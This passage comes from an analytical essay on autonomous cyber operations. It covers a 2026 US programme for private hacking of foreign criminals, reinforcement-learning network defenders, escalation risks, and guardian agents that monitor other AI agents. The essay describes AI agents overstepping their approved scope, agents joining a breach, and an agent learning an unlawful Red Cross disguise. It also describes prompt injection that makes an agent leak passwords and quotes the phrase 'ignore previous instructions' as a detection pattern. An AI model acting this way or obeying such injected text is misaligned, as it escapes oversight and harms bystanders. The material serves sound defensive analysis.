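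A company must first pass vetting of its technical skill, staff and premises security. It can then collect leads, including from private clients, and propose operations on a standard form. Two executive directors, one from each department, must review every proposal and approve it in writing before the company acts. The company may carry out "surveillance operations", which means entering a system without its owner's permission and staying hidden, or "effects operations", which can go as far as destroying systems and their data. It reports to the National Coordination Center, the federal office that runs the programme, and undergoes an evaluation at least once a year.

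The programme permits action against foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against the American government, American persons or American interests. It excludes groups that belong to a foreign government or operate wholly under its direction, but officials must assume that a group has no such connection unless "clear intelligence" establishes one.

News reports and law firms' summaries have made some of the safeguards sound firmer than they are. Engadget's *US government to allow private companies to carry out cyberattacks* describes a compulsory bond of $1 million, which a company loses if it disobeys. The text allows the two departments to demand a bond of at least that size but doesn't require them to. It also doesn't direct any of the money to people the company has harmed. The directors may not approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to an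 armed attack under international law. Mondaq's *White House Launches Program For Private Sector Cyber Operations* presents this as a limit on the whole government, but the wording binds only the two directors. Tom's Hardware reports that the authority to approve such operations is in a classified annex.

A company must also stop an operation if it discovers that it has gone beyond its approval, for instance by hitting an American or a computer in the United States. It must limit how much of the collected information it keeps and immediately tell the coordination centre. The centre tells the Justice Department, but the memorandum does not require anyone to tell the American affected.

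The departments had 60 days, until October 11, to write the operating procedures. On October 15, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still preparing the program and had not settled how to pay or protect companies. By early December, neither department appeared to have published procedures, and no company appeared to have announced that it had joined. Work may have gone further in private, since the memorandum does not require publication and the rules for selecting targets must follow the classified annex. A status report is due in February 2027, but it goes to two White House officials, not to Congress or the public.

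A milder scheme did start in November, in the same coordination centre. Help Net Security's *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims’ cash* (2026) describes a unit that passes intelligence about scams to companies, which can pause a victim's payment, take down a malicious domain or ban a scammer's account. The companies act under their own terms of service, and seizures still need a court order. If a company bans a shopkeeper's account by mistake, the shopkeeper at least knows which company to complain to, although the faulty intelligence came from outside it.

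### Approval by a judge and approval by officials

A judge who signs a warrant has no part in the operation and gains nothing if it goes ahead. A law enforcement agent has to swear to facts that establish probable cause, and the papers usually become public later, which is how outsiders know what command the FBI sent to the Exchange servers. The two executive directors, by contrast, run the programme whose operations they approve. They have to coordinate, which might work as a check if one department is willing to hold up the other's plans. But both departments answer to the same president, who has declared that he wants the private sector used more.

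This comparison is a little unfair to the programme, because a judge would not normally be involved. The American constitution's protection against unreasonable searches does not generally cover foreigners' property abroad, and American intelligence agencies and the military don't get a warrant before breaking into a foreign network. NPR's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) notes that government agencies did this work before. Compared with that practice, the memorandum changes who does the hacking more than who approves it. If an operation is directed at an American or otherwise raises a constitutional question, the memorandum also requires the Justice Department to check whether it needs a judge's authorisation and, if so, to obtain it beforehand.

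Foreign bystanders get much less protection. Suppose a ransomware gang has hijacked an old server at a dental practice in Lyon and uses it to pass on stolen files. An approved operation against the gang could wipe the server, along with the dentist's appointment book. The memorandum requires a framework to ensure that operations target only criminal groups, and this operation would comply because its target was the gang. The memorandum's examples of operations going too far all involve American persons or American computers. The dentist would not receive even the late notice that owners of Exchange servers got, so she would probably assume the disk had failed. The memorandum's final section also states that it creates no enforceable right against the United States.

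Lazar's question about who holds the power therefore has different answers for different people. Americans can vote out the government that runs the programme, and a later president can cancel it. For them, the programme is an improvement on the vigilantes, whom nobody appointed. The dentist is subject to a power her own country never granted and she can't contest, which is close to what Pettit means by domination.

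### The objections and the government's answers

The government's case begins with the scale of the losses. Victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's complaint centre in 2025, and, according to Help Net Security, the government believes most victims never report. Many of the gangs work from countries that will not arrest them, so indictments accomplish little. According to the memorandum, American companies have a scale and speed that the government has underused. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), likewise presents the programme as a way for federal law enforcement to draw on private skill. Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, argued in September that letting businesses help to deter cybercrime would benefit all Americans (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director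 defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). In March, according to Tom's Hardware, he had said that the administration did not mean companies should run offensive campaigns when it asked industry for help.

Many critics worry about blaming the wrong group, which is easy to do because attackers work through other people's machines and copy one another's methods. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* argues that attribution is still too inaccurate for this kind of work. Even when investigators have the right gang, they may not know whether it works for a state, and Mondaq's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment Of Program For Private-Sector Participation In Cyber Operations* expects this to be difficult to judge. To guard against misattribution, the government relies on review by officials, along with checks across the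 State Department, the military and the intelligence agencies so that operations don't collide. It also presumes that a gang is independent of any state, because many Russian ransomware crews operate with their government's tolerance but not on its orders, and a stricter test might put them out of reach. If that presumption is wrong, an American contractor will have attacked an arm of a foreign state, which may well take the intrusion for preparation for something worse, a problem known as the cybersecurity dilemma.

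The word "privateering" in Fair Observer's title refers to the private warships that governments once licensed to capture enemy vessels, and whose crews lived on what they took. The comparison is partly unfair, because nothing in the memorandum lets companies keep what they find. But the worry about profit still applies, because companies may sign commercial agreements with private clients, take threat information from them, and use it to propose operations. A bank that pays a security company will want the fraudsters who target it dealt with first, and the company has a reason to make every gang look like a good target. Companies have to disclose these agreements, and officials make the final decision, but the officials will be reading a proposal written by the company that wants the work, much as the North Carolina judge read Microsoft's list. The incentive to oversell targets gets worse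 if the government pays per operation. Paying a fixed fee and having someone else check the evidence would weaken it.

Taking part also carries risks for the companies and their employees. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers*, another law firm's analysis, warns that operations could provoke foreign states and criminals to step up their attacks, including on participating companies. Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy, quoted by Tom's Hardware, said that Americans involved "could easily be classified as non-uniformed combatants while traveling overseas". Engadget adds that other countries could prosecute employees of American contractors, as the United States has done with foreign hackers, and the memorandum offers those employees no protection against this.

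The programme doesn't protect companies from lawsuits either. Mondaq's *White House Launches Program For Private Sector Cyber Operations* concludes that they gain no new legal protection because the programme rests on the president's action alone, and Weinstein, Podair and Saini (2026) give the same warning in *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators*. Companies see this as a gap for Congress to fill. The dentist in Lyon might prefer that Congress leave it open, because a lawsuit against the contractor may be her only remedy. If Congress grants immunity, it ought to provide another way to compensate people like her, and the bond would be an obvious way to fund it.

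*The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, concludes that the memorandum lacks details that will "make or break the effort", and that still seems right. The programme also lost a prominent defender in November, when the White House replaced Cairncross. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* attributes the change to doubts about his credentials and does not mention the hacking programme.

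### Software that picks its own targets

Neither Rule 41 nor the memorandum addresses an AI agent that selects its own targets. Rule 41 is about officers who carry out warrants. The memorandum does not mention AI agents, and its only reference to automation is an instruction for the coordination centre to use it to streamline the programme "wherever appropriate". The FBI's cyber strategy of September 2026 does mention AI agents. Mondaq's *Declassified* summarises it as planning for agentic AI "subject to human review and legal controls", alongside court-authorised tools for remote disruption, but the quoted phrase could describe almost any arrangement.

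Read literally, the memorandum rules out an agent that acts on unapproved targets, because every operation needs written approval first. It leaves open how much one approval can cover. An approval might list twelve servers and a command to run on each. It might also cover "the infrastructure" of a named gang. If an agent then works out which machines belong to the gang, the agent is choosing the targets, not the officials who gave the approval.

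A court can meaningfully approve actions that happen too fast for anyone to review individually, provided that a person has fixed both the command and the test for sending it beforehand, and that a mistake does little harm. In 2011 the substitute Coreflood server answered hundreds of thousands of signals a day, and no official looked at them one by one. The court had approved a single command and a single test, which was whether a machine had called in as a Coreflood victim. The PlugX warrants worked in much the same way. Mistakes do little harm in such cases because a computer ignores a stop command for malware it doesn't have.

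A gang that is fighting back can move to new servers within minutes. A list of twelve addresses is then out of date, and some of the abandoned addresses may have passed to other customers. Whoever runs the operation will then want an agent that follows the gang from machine to machine and decides for itself what to disable. Crowell's *License to Hack*, another law firm's guide, predicts that such tools will "quickly outpace human oversight" and exceed what officials have approved, exposing companies to lost bonds and lawsuits "at machine speed".

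The duty to stop would not help much, because it begins only when the company discovers that something has gone wrong. If an agent disables one server every second and an employee takes ten minutes to notice the mistake, it will have disabled 600 servers. Officials could require the agent to halt whenever it reaches a machine outside the approved list, but that would slow it down a lot. Or they could let it act alone only where the action is easy to undo, such as redirecting a domain, and require a person's approval before it destroys anything. The second rule seems better, although redirecting a domain can still take an innocent shop offline for a day.

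Automation could also weaken the government's part in approval. If companies' agents produce hundreds of proposals a day, the coordination centre will be tempted to let software check them and pass on the ones that look sound. The two directors would still sign each one, as the memorandum requires, but a director signing three hundred in an eight-hour day would have about a minute and a half for each.

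## Agents that defend military networks and power grids

An intruder in a warship's network or a power grid can act before officials approve a response, so defence laboratories have spent several years training software that chooses the response itself. Most of this software guards only its owner's network, so it raises fewer questions of mandate than a worm or a hack-back contractor. It can still harm the people it serves, and when its owner is a state, a rival may mistake its defensive work for the start of an attack.

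### Learning to defend a simulated factory

Researchers mostly train these agents by reinforcement learning. An agent tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts learns to favour actions that lead to higher total rewards. Researchers cannot let it practise on a working network with real intruders inside, so they build simulated networks. The most widely used are the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, describe the second contest, which they helped to run at Australia's defence science agency.

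The contestants defend an imaginary factory whose network has 13 machines in three zones. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) lists five user computers in the first zone, three servers and the defender's own machine in the second, and four operational machines in the third. One of the operational machines is the server that keeps the factory running. The attacker starts each game in full control of one user computer and has to work inwards through the firewalls. On each new machine, it looks for a flaw, exploits it and then raises its access to full control. If it reaches the operational server, it can disrupt the factory.

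The defender sees only part of this. Its Monitor action sweeps the whole network for signs of activity, and Analyse inspects one machine closely. It can also plant any of eight decoys, which are fake services that waste the attacker's time. Remove kills the attacker's process but fails once the attacker has full control of the machine. Restore works even then, because it rebuilds the machine from a clean copy, but it interrupts whatever the machine was doing. The defender can use Analyse, Remove, Restore or any of the decoys on any of 13 machines. With Monitor and doing nothing, that makes 145 options, and it picks one per turn. It cannot cut a machine off from the network, although commercial security tools do this routinely.

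After every turn the defender receives a reward, which is always zero or negative:

reward = −0.1 × (h − 1) − s − b − 10 × r

Here h is the number of ordinary computers that the attacker fully controls, and s is the number of servers. The formula subtracts one from h because the defender can never dislodge the attacker from the computer where it started. b is 1 if the defender used Restore that turn, and r is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. If the attacker holds three computers and one server, and the defender uses Restore to rebuild a machine, the defender loses 0.2 + 1 + 1 = 2.2 points that turn, or 12.2 if the attacker also disrupts the operational server.

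These numbers determine what the agent learns to tolerate. The penalty for rebuilding a machine equals the penalty for leaving one ordinary computer in the attacker's hands for ten turns, so with fewer than ten turns left, an agent that expects no further spread scores better by leaving the intruder there. The rebuilding penalty is also the same for every machine, although the factory's managers would probably consider rebuilding the operational server more serious than rebuilding a receptionist's computer.

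Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, trained agents on a modified version of this network for 500,000 turns, in games of 200 turns each. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, but limits each change so that one lucky game doesn't undo earlier learning. It multiplies a penalty's weight by 0.99 for each turn of delay, so a penalty 100 turns away has about 37 percent of its full weight.

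The entries did well by the contest's own standard. Kiely and colleagues ran each one through 1,000 games for every combination of attacker and game length. Against an attacker that explores the network methodically, the best entry lost about 17 points in 100 turns and the worst about 68. Against an attacker that does nothing, almost every entry scored a perfect zero, meaning it never rebuilt a machine without cause. The three leading entries reached similar scores by quite different methods, so a buyer could not tell from the scores alone how an entry would behave. One inspected machines and removed intruders early, while the others mainly planted decoys.

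Averages can also hide rare disasters. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a winning entry in one of the challenges lost an average of 8.09 points over 100 turns against the most direct attacker. Because the defender loses 10 points for each turn the operational server is compromised, the paper concludes that on average the server is never compromised. But if the server were compromised for ten turns in one game out of fifty, the average would drop by only two points. The simulator also had faults. *CybORG++* (2024) found that only certain kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty in the second contest, so some agents may have learned to ignore intrusions that should have lost them points.

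### Harm from a well-meant defender

The most ordinary harm is that the defender disrupts the service it protects. The fourth CAGE challenge, which has a team of defenders and a larger network, tries to discourage this by deducting points for work that simulated users lose and services they cannot reach. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the contest and two of its leading defenders in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*. One defender, KEEP, lost about 191 points per 500-turn game, and 41.4 percent of that came from a one-point penalty for each Restore, which means it rebuilt machines nearly 80 times a game. By KEEP's own criterion, only 45.6 percent of its rebuilds were correct. The rest presumably interrupted machines that people could have kept using.

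Rice and colleagues then made the attacker move faster and spend more of its effort on disruption. Losses rose about sixfold for both KEEP and the other defender. A defender's score therefore applies only to the attacker it faced, and network operators don't know in advance how a real attacker will behave. Rice and colleagues also say they know of no defender in production whose responses come from reinforcement learning. Companies do let software isolate or rebuild machines without human approval, but that software follows rules that people wrote.

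Trying harder to avoid disruption is not a complete answer. An agent that puts off rebuilding a server to keep it available may let a thief copy the database. Mujtaba and colleagues therefore let the operator change priorities during an attack, without retraining. They keep the trained agent and add a second set of preferences that favours, say, availability. The probability of each action then becomes

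(1 − α) × (trained agent's probability) + α × (second set's probability)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the trained agent decides alone, and at 1 the operator's priority decides. An adaptive version moves α as the state of the network changes. In simulation this worked on networks of 16 to 61 machines, while building the same priorities into the training reward failed on the larger ones. It is a real improvement, because a person can see and change the priority that governs the agent. But the person is the operator. A customer who depends on the network has no hand on α.

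An attacker can also provoke the defender into causing the damage. An old form of this attack works without AI. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so someone can lock a colleague out by typing wrong passwords on purpose. Similarly, an attacker who knows what makes an agent rebuild or isolate a machine could fake those signs on a healthy hospital server so that the hospital's own defender takes it offline. None of the scripted attackers in the second CAGE contest tries this, but the results do show that an attacker's behavior affects the defender's. One leading entry used Restore more often against the exploring attacker than against the direct one.

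Attackers can also manipulate agents built on language models through the text those agents read. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes how an agent that gathers intelligence about threats could read a web page with hidden instructions and send passwords to an outside server. If that agent could also isolate machines, the hidden instructions might name a machine to isolate. Predictable rules make provocation easier, which complicates Lazar's demand that people know in advance the rules that bind them. But a grid operator can publish which actions its defender may take and who answers for them without publishing the exact reading that triggers each action.

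### A ruse that nobody programmed

Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, and Adriaan Wiese, who runs a defence-technology company, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) that a military defence agent could learn to disguise its network as the Red Cross's. They report no experiment or incident in which an agent has done so.

The argument assumes an agent that has to minimise successful attacks and may choose how to do it. The agent might learn from past data that attackers hit Red Cross systems less often, or read online that the organisation's status brings protection. Many defence agents can already create decoys that resemble someone else's systems. If a fake Red Cross page reduces attacks by a law-abiding opponent, the agent scores better by putting one up, and its operators may never notice.

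Hiding behind the Red Cross emblem would be unlawful even for a network that only defends itself. The law of armed conflict forbids any improper use of protected emblems, and on Kwik and Wiese's first reading this applies even if the operators neither intended nor foresaw it. The network might not be committing perfidy, a separate and better-known offence, which means winning an enemy's trust by pretending to have legal protection, then betraying that trust to kill, injure or capture. The rule on the Red Cross emblem is strict because soldiers who learn that it may hide a military server have less reason to spare a real hospital. Posing as an ordinary civilian network seems to be lawful in a purely defensive role, while lawyers disagree about posing as the enemy.

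An agent trained in the second CAGE contest could not pose as an aid organisation, because none of its eight decoys imitates one. Even if it could, the scripted attackers would not spare it, so it would gain no reward. The danger arises only if an agent has freer tools, such as the ability to write its own web pages, and some evidence that the disguise works. Language-model agents may well have both. The paper proposes training the agent further with human supervision so that certain names, signs and addresses are off limits. It also supports a digital emblem that the Red Cross is developing, which carries a cryptographic certificate that an agent would be very unlikely to forge. A ban built into the agent's tools seems safer than one it has to learn, because an agent without access to an emblem can't rediscover its uses.

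Kwik returned to the subject with Samuel White and Dora Velenczei in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). The article is about deliberate deception and mostly leaves aside ruses that a system discovers alone. But the three note that a state caught deceiving deliberately could claim its system had learned to do so by accident. Investigators would need access to the system and its design history to tell whether the deception was ordered or accidental, and the state would control both.

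### When defence looks like preparation for attack

In 1978 the American political scientist Robert Jervis set out the classic analysis of the security dilemma. A state that arms itself only to be safe makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too, and all of them can end up in more danger although none wanted a fight. The problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and the tools for both look alike. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* applies the idea to computer networks. A state has a defensive reason to look inside its rivals' networks before they strike, but a rival that discovers the intrusion cannot tell it from preparation for an attack.

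Governments defend themselves in part by penetrating rival networks. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) counts this among their defensive tasks because it gives warning of what an adversary can do and intends to do. It also lets governments disrupt attacks before or while they happen. The same access would be equally useful for an attack.

Suppose two countries, Estmark and Vesland, share a power line, distrust each other and want only to be left alone. Estmark's grid operator notices unexplained probing. To find out whether Vesland is behind it, Estmark's intelligence service breaks into a Vesland military network and leaves a program that copies planning documents. Its orders forbid any damage.

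A month later Vesland finds the program. Its engineers see no destructive code, but they see a channel through which Estmark could send some, much as Hajime's author could send his worm a new module. They can't read Estmark's orders. If the defence minister wrongly assumes the program is for espionage, Vesland may lose its electricity in a war. If she wrongly assumes it is for an attack, she has apparently wasted only some effort, so she assumes an attack. She has the program removed, then orders her own service to break into Estmark's grid controls, both to learn what Estmark is planning and to be able to retaliate if it strikes.

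The escalation starts with her second order. Removing the program made Vesland safer without harming Estmark, whereas entering the grid put Estmark's population at risk. States expect to find spies in military planning networks, so the first intrusion is a less convincing starting point. A program among a substation's controls is much harder to explain as spying.

Suppose Estmark also uses an autonomous agent to defend its grid. The agent detects the new intruder in a substation near the border, classifies the intrusion as the start of an attack, and isolates the substation within milliseconds. This also takes down the shared line, and several towns in Vesland lose power in January. Vesland's minister takes the outage for the attack she feared, although both governments acted only for safety and the agent did what its designers intended.

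She could have stopped this earlier by closing the hole, keeping the program as evidence and telephoning Estmark to complain. Estmark would probably deny everything, but the call would give both sides time. They could also agree to stay out of each other's grid controls. Any foreign program found there would break the agreement, whatever its purpose. Estmark could have prevented the outage in Vesland by allowing only a person to disconnect the shared line, though this would have left the intruder in place a little longer. If no delay was safe, an automatic message to Vesland's grid operator could at least have explained the outage as it happened.

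The dilemma is easy to overstate, since states have spied on one another's networks for decades without going to war over it. Lohn reviews 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Jervis collected with Jason Healey and Divyam Nandrajog, including one that such conflict has not yet escalated out of cyberspace. Healey and Jervis have also suggested that hacking may relieve tensions between states. But that record comes largely from operations in which people chose each step and had time to reconsider, so it is less reassuring about two automated systems, or about any agents that contractors run under the August 2026 memorandum.

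Another assumption in the story is that Vesland is innocent. If Vesland had been planning an attack, Estmark's intrusion might have been very useful. Estmark cannot know beforehand whether Vesland is planning one, so a blanket rule against looking could keep it from discovering a real plan.

### Approval that comes too late

The case against waiting for a person has grown stronger since 2023. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warn that defences which rely on human analysis may soon stop working. They cite a September 2025 espionage campaign against about thirty organisations in which AI agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work. They also cite the security company Palo Alto Networks, which reported that the fastest quarter of intruders took data out four times as quickly in 2025 as a year before. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security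 Institute found that two models could complete a simulated 32-step intrusion without human help.

The simulated networks were small and weakly defended, and Csernatoni and Pawlak add that one of the two models struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. Strong security may therefore delay attackers, though perhaps not for long as models improve. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mostly recommend better detection, including decoys for hostile agents, software that sorts alerts, and a global exchange for warnings. Faster detection helps human defenders as well as automated ones.

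A British military research programme, described in Frazer-Nash's newsletter *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2025), hopes to go further, with "Full Auto" defence for military platforms. By the programme's own account, trained agents beat rules written by human experts and defended a real network against a real attack at machine speed. Frazer-Nash, the engineering company that leads part of the work, is more modest about immediate uses and says that several of the concepts are ready to support human defenders.

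There are many levels of autonomy between an agent that acts entirely on its own and one that needs human approval for every action. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) tried to map this range in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a roadmap from research centres in Washington and London. They expected the technology to take years. According to CSET's *Summary of Autonomous Cyber Defense*, experts disagreed about which tasks an agent should have and where it should operate.

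A cautious designer can limit an agent's autonomy by task, so that it may isolate an office laptop but never touch a server, or by circumstance, so that a ship's agent may act alone only when the ship has lost contact with shore. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) reports a proposal by Oesch and colleagues to use several agents with one small function each, because an agent with fewer possible actions is easier to train. Such an agent is also easier to hold to its mandate, since an auditor can read the whole list of what it may do. The drawback is that an inventive attacker will look for a move that none of the agents covers.

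Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a paper from Canada's Balsillie School, try to write such limits for electricity grids. They start from what they call the governance latency gap. A grid may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent a chain of failures, while the procedures for approving this take minutes or longer. People must therefore exercise their authority beforehand, when they design the system. The paper proposes four principles:

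- The operator declares an "autonomy envelope". It lists the actions the system may take alone, the equipment it must not alter, how long its actions may last without renewal, and a safe state for when its sensors fail.
- The system hands over to a person, or drops to a mode with fewer powers, when it crosses a threshold.
- It keeps tamper-resistant records from which an independent party can reconstruct each decision.
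- Operators of connected grids warn one another about automatic actions that may affect them, and share standards for envelopes and audits.

Under the second principle, the system must escalate if t > T, or confidence < τC, or risk > τR, or externality > τX. These conditions mean that it has acted for longer than its limit, that it is too unsure of its diagnosis, or that the estimated danger or the effect on outsiders is too large. Operators and regulators could debate and set these numerical limits before anything goes wrong. In the Estmark case, the effect on Vesland's towns should have exceeded τX and stopped the agent from isolating the substation on its own.

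It would have done so only if the agent had estimated that effect correctly, which is the scheme's weak point. The confidence and risk scores may come from the same software that an attacker is trying to fool. A successful provocation makes the agent confident in a wrong diagnosis, which then passes the confidence test. The list of forbidden equipment is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. Under the paper's rules, the software may change the safety logic of a protection relay, the device that disconnects a line when the current becomes dangerous, only under emergency authority. The paper does not specify who can declare that emergency, and any operator under attack will be tempted to declare one.

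The principles also overlap on deception. Yazdinejad and colleagues give it as an example of an action the system may take alone, but also list it among the triggers for human intervention. An operator could reconcile the two by approving a few fixed decoys in advance and requiring a person's consent for any new disguise. This would also address most of Kwik and Wiese's worry, since a false Red Cross page would count as a new disguise.

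Speed is a weaker objection to this kind of control than to approval at the moment of action, because checking the envelope takes no time. The court used this method for Coreflood when it set in advance both the command and the test for sending it. A grid is a harder case because mistakes do more harm, and some of the people harmed live across a border. The fourth principle matters most for them. Vesland's operator can learn from a warning why the power has gone, but the warning doesn't give Vesland any say in whether Estmark's agent may cut it. The paper also suggests agreements between neighbouring operators on which automatic actions are acceptable, which would give Vesland a say.

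## Guardian agents that supervise a company's other agents

A company that runs dozens of AI agents may assign another agent to watch them and stop any that misbehave. This guardian has the clearest mandate of any autonomous defender, because the company owns both it and the agents it polices. A retailer needs nobody's consent to stop its own invoicing agent, whereas Estmark would have needed Vesland's consent before its software could rightly cut the shared power line.

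Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, defines a guardian agent as "AI designed to monitor other AI" in its guide *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI*. It recommends guardians because companies will soon run more AI than their staff can check. Gartner expects guardians first to test whether other systems produce accurate output, then to observe how those systems work, and eventually to detect and shut down "rogue AI" before it does harm. A guardian that can shut down an agent without approval is an autonomous defender.

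Owning the agents doesn't settle every question about a guardian's legitimacy, as Lazar's example of the disabled car showed. If a hospital's guardian stops the agent that renews prescriptions, the agent has no grievance, but a patient may run out of medicine. A guardian may also monitor people. One of Gartner's examples is a guardian that checks whether a newly licensed teenage driver has arrived safely. A parent may have good reason to want this, but ownership can't justify monitoring a teenager as it can justify monitoring the parent's own software.

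### Who watches and who may quarantine

Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, set out a design in which one agent watches and another decides what to do. It is meant for agents that work together by posting messages where all of them can read them. One poisoned message can then mislead the whole group, and several agents can collude in ways that no single participant would notice. (In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, about 700 agents joined the attack after finding a message board they should not have had, as Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, reported.) Gosmar and Dahl call the watcher a Sentinel and the decision-maker a Coordinator. Their prototype, which plans trips, works like this:

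1. Three agents (a planner, a researcher and a vendor) post messages to a shared channel called the Floor.
2. The Sentinel reads every message. It looks for phrases typical of attacks, such as "ignore previous instructions", and checks whether a sender has posted more than eight messages in ten seconds. It can also have a language model rate how risky the message is.
3. If any check raises an alarm, the Sentinel posts an alert on the Floor, sends it to a dashboard and reports it to the Coordinator.
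4. The Coordinator applies a fixed policy. If the alert is severe, it quarantines the sender, and the system silently drops whatever that sender posts next.
5. The Coordinator announces its decision on the Floor. A log keeps every message and alert.

The wider design lets a Sentinel refer a case to a human, and Gosmar and Dahl write that human override and analyst oversight should be explicit. But the prototype goes from alarm to quarantine without human involvement, so a company that adopts it has to decide when to alert a person.

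The separation of the two roles only partly resembles that between a police officer and a magistrate, because a magistrate examines the evidence, while the Coordinator in the prototype looks up the type of alert in its policy. If the Sentinel has misread a message, the Coordinator will usually act on the mistake. The public announcement is a real merit because it lets every agent on the Floor, and anyone who reads the log, find out who stopped the sender, whereas most of the vigilantes' victims could not find out who had stopped them.

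The company also has to choose where to put the Sentinel. In the prototype, it only monitors messages. This causes no delay, but the other agents may read a poisoned message before the Coordinator reacts. A Sentinel could instead act as a gateway that every message must pass through. It could then block an attack before delivery, but it would delay every message, and the whole conversation would stop if it failed. A company can also attach a separate Sentinel to each agent, or combine all three arrangements.

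The wait matters because the best detector was slow. Gemma 4, a language model with about 12 billion parameters, took 9.5 seconds on average to inspect a message on a laptop, while the phrase check took a small fraction of a millisecond. Faster hardware would narrow the gap. Still, the delay complicates the argument that a defender must act alone because it is so quick, since an employee could at least have glanced at the message in that time.

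### How often the Sentinel was wrong

Gosmar and Dahl tested the detectors on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks. Gemma 4 caught 419 of the 500 attacks and flagged 57 harmless messages, or 11.4 percent. When the phrase check and the behavioural checks could also raise alarms, the Sentinel caught no additional attacks but flagged 84 harmless messages, or 16.8 percent. All the extra false positives came from the phrase check. The harmless messages it flagged contained suspicious phrases for innocent reasons, such as revising an itinerary or quoting an attack to discuss it.

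In a separate test of 100 longer conversations, the behavioural checks caught 40 of the 50 hostile ones. They also flagged all 25 conversations in which somebody had a legitimate reason to repeat a question, because they count messages and ignore their content. They would have flagged the freight broker's agent too, for its rapid retries. Gosmar and Dahl sensibly conclude that such a check should inform a decision but not determine it.

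The Sentinel was also poor at distinguishing between kinds of attack. Gemma 4 detected 44 of the 50 impersonation attempts, but labelled only eight of them as impersonation. Such errors make it harder to meet Lazar's requirement that the powerful use the least power that achieves the aim. If an intruder has stolen an agent's password, cancelling the password may be enough, but a guardian that misidentifies the attack can't reliably choose that milder remedy.

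These rates don't apply directly to a working company. Gosmar and Dahl deliberately made the harmless messages difficult to classify, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms. But a language model wrote the attacks, and another language model may recognise them more easily than attacks written by people.

### The drone experiment

*Enforcement Agents* (Tamang and Bora, 2025) tests guardians with a more drastic power, which is to change how an offender behaves instead of silencing it. Six simulated drones patrol a flat map and protect a small zone at its centre, while a new enemy appears every 15 steps. One randomly chosen drone is malicious, which here means it ignores nearby enemies. If an enforcer sees a drone doing this, it "reforms" the drone, making it obedient again. A run succeeds if the zone survives for 1,200 steps, or about two minutes.

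Tamang and Bora ran the simulation 30 times each with no enforcer, one and two.

| Enforcers | Successful runs | Success rate | Runs in which an enforcer reformed the malicious drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 30 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 of 30 | 3.3% | 4 |
| 2 | 8 of 30 | 26.7% | 19 |

These figures come from the log of individual runs. The paper's summary gives 7.4 percent for one enforcer, which doesn't match the single success in the log.

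One success in thirty is hardly distinguishable from none. The improvement with two enforcers is probably real, but the zone still fell in 22 of the 30 runs, including 11 in which the enforcers had reformed the malicious drone. The most likely explanation is that two enforcers cover more of the map, since Tamang and Bora blame many failures on an enforcer's limited range. A company can learn little from that about guardians for software, which can usually read every message.

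The experiment also doesn't show whether anyone should trust an enforcer. The enforcers were always loyal, and Tamang and Bora don't report how often the enforcers intervened against one of the five healthy drones. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell a passive drone from a malicious one. A real drone might ignore an enemy because its battery is low or another drone is already dealing with that enemy. An enforcer that rewrote the passive drone would then be causing trouble itself.

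### When nearly everything is harmless

In Gosmar and Dahl's test half the messages were attacks, and in each drone simulation one drone in six was malicious. Attacks inside a company are much rarer, and this makes a bigger difference than most people expect. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, 100 of them malicious. Suppose also that its guardian is far more accurate than Gemma 4 was, catching 99 percent of the malicious actions and wrongly flagging only 0.1 percent of the rest.

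- Malicious actions blocked: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- Harmless actions blocked: 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000
- Share of blocked actions that are malicious: 99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

The general formula is

share = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the proportion of actions that are malicious, r is the proportion of malicious actions that the guardian catches, and f is the proportion of harmless actions that it flags. Here p is one in 100,000, so f has to be tiny before the blocks are mostly right. For even half of them to be correct, the guardian could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 100,000.

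In the test, 88 percent of the messages that Gemma 4 flagged were attacks. At the same error rates, it would flag about 84 of this company's malicious actions and 1.14 million harmless ones, so roughly one flag in 13,600 would be correct. If it raised a tenth as many false alarms on ordinary traffic, it would still raise more than a thousand for each attack it caught.

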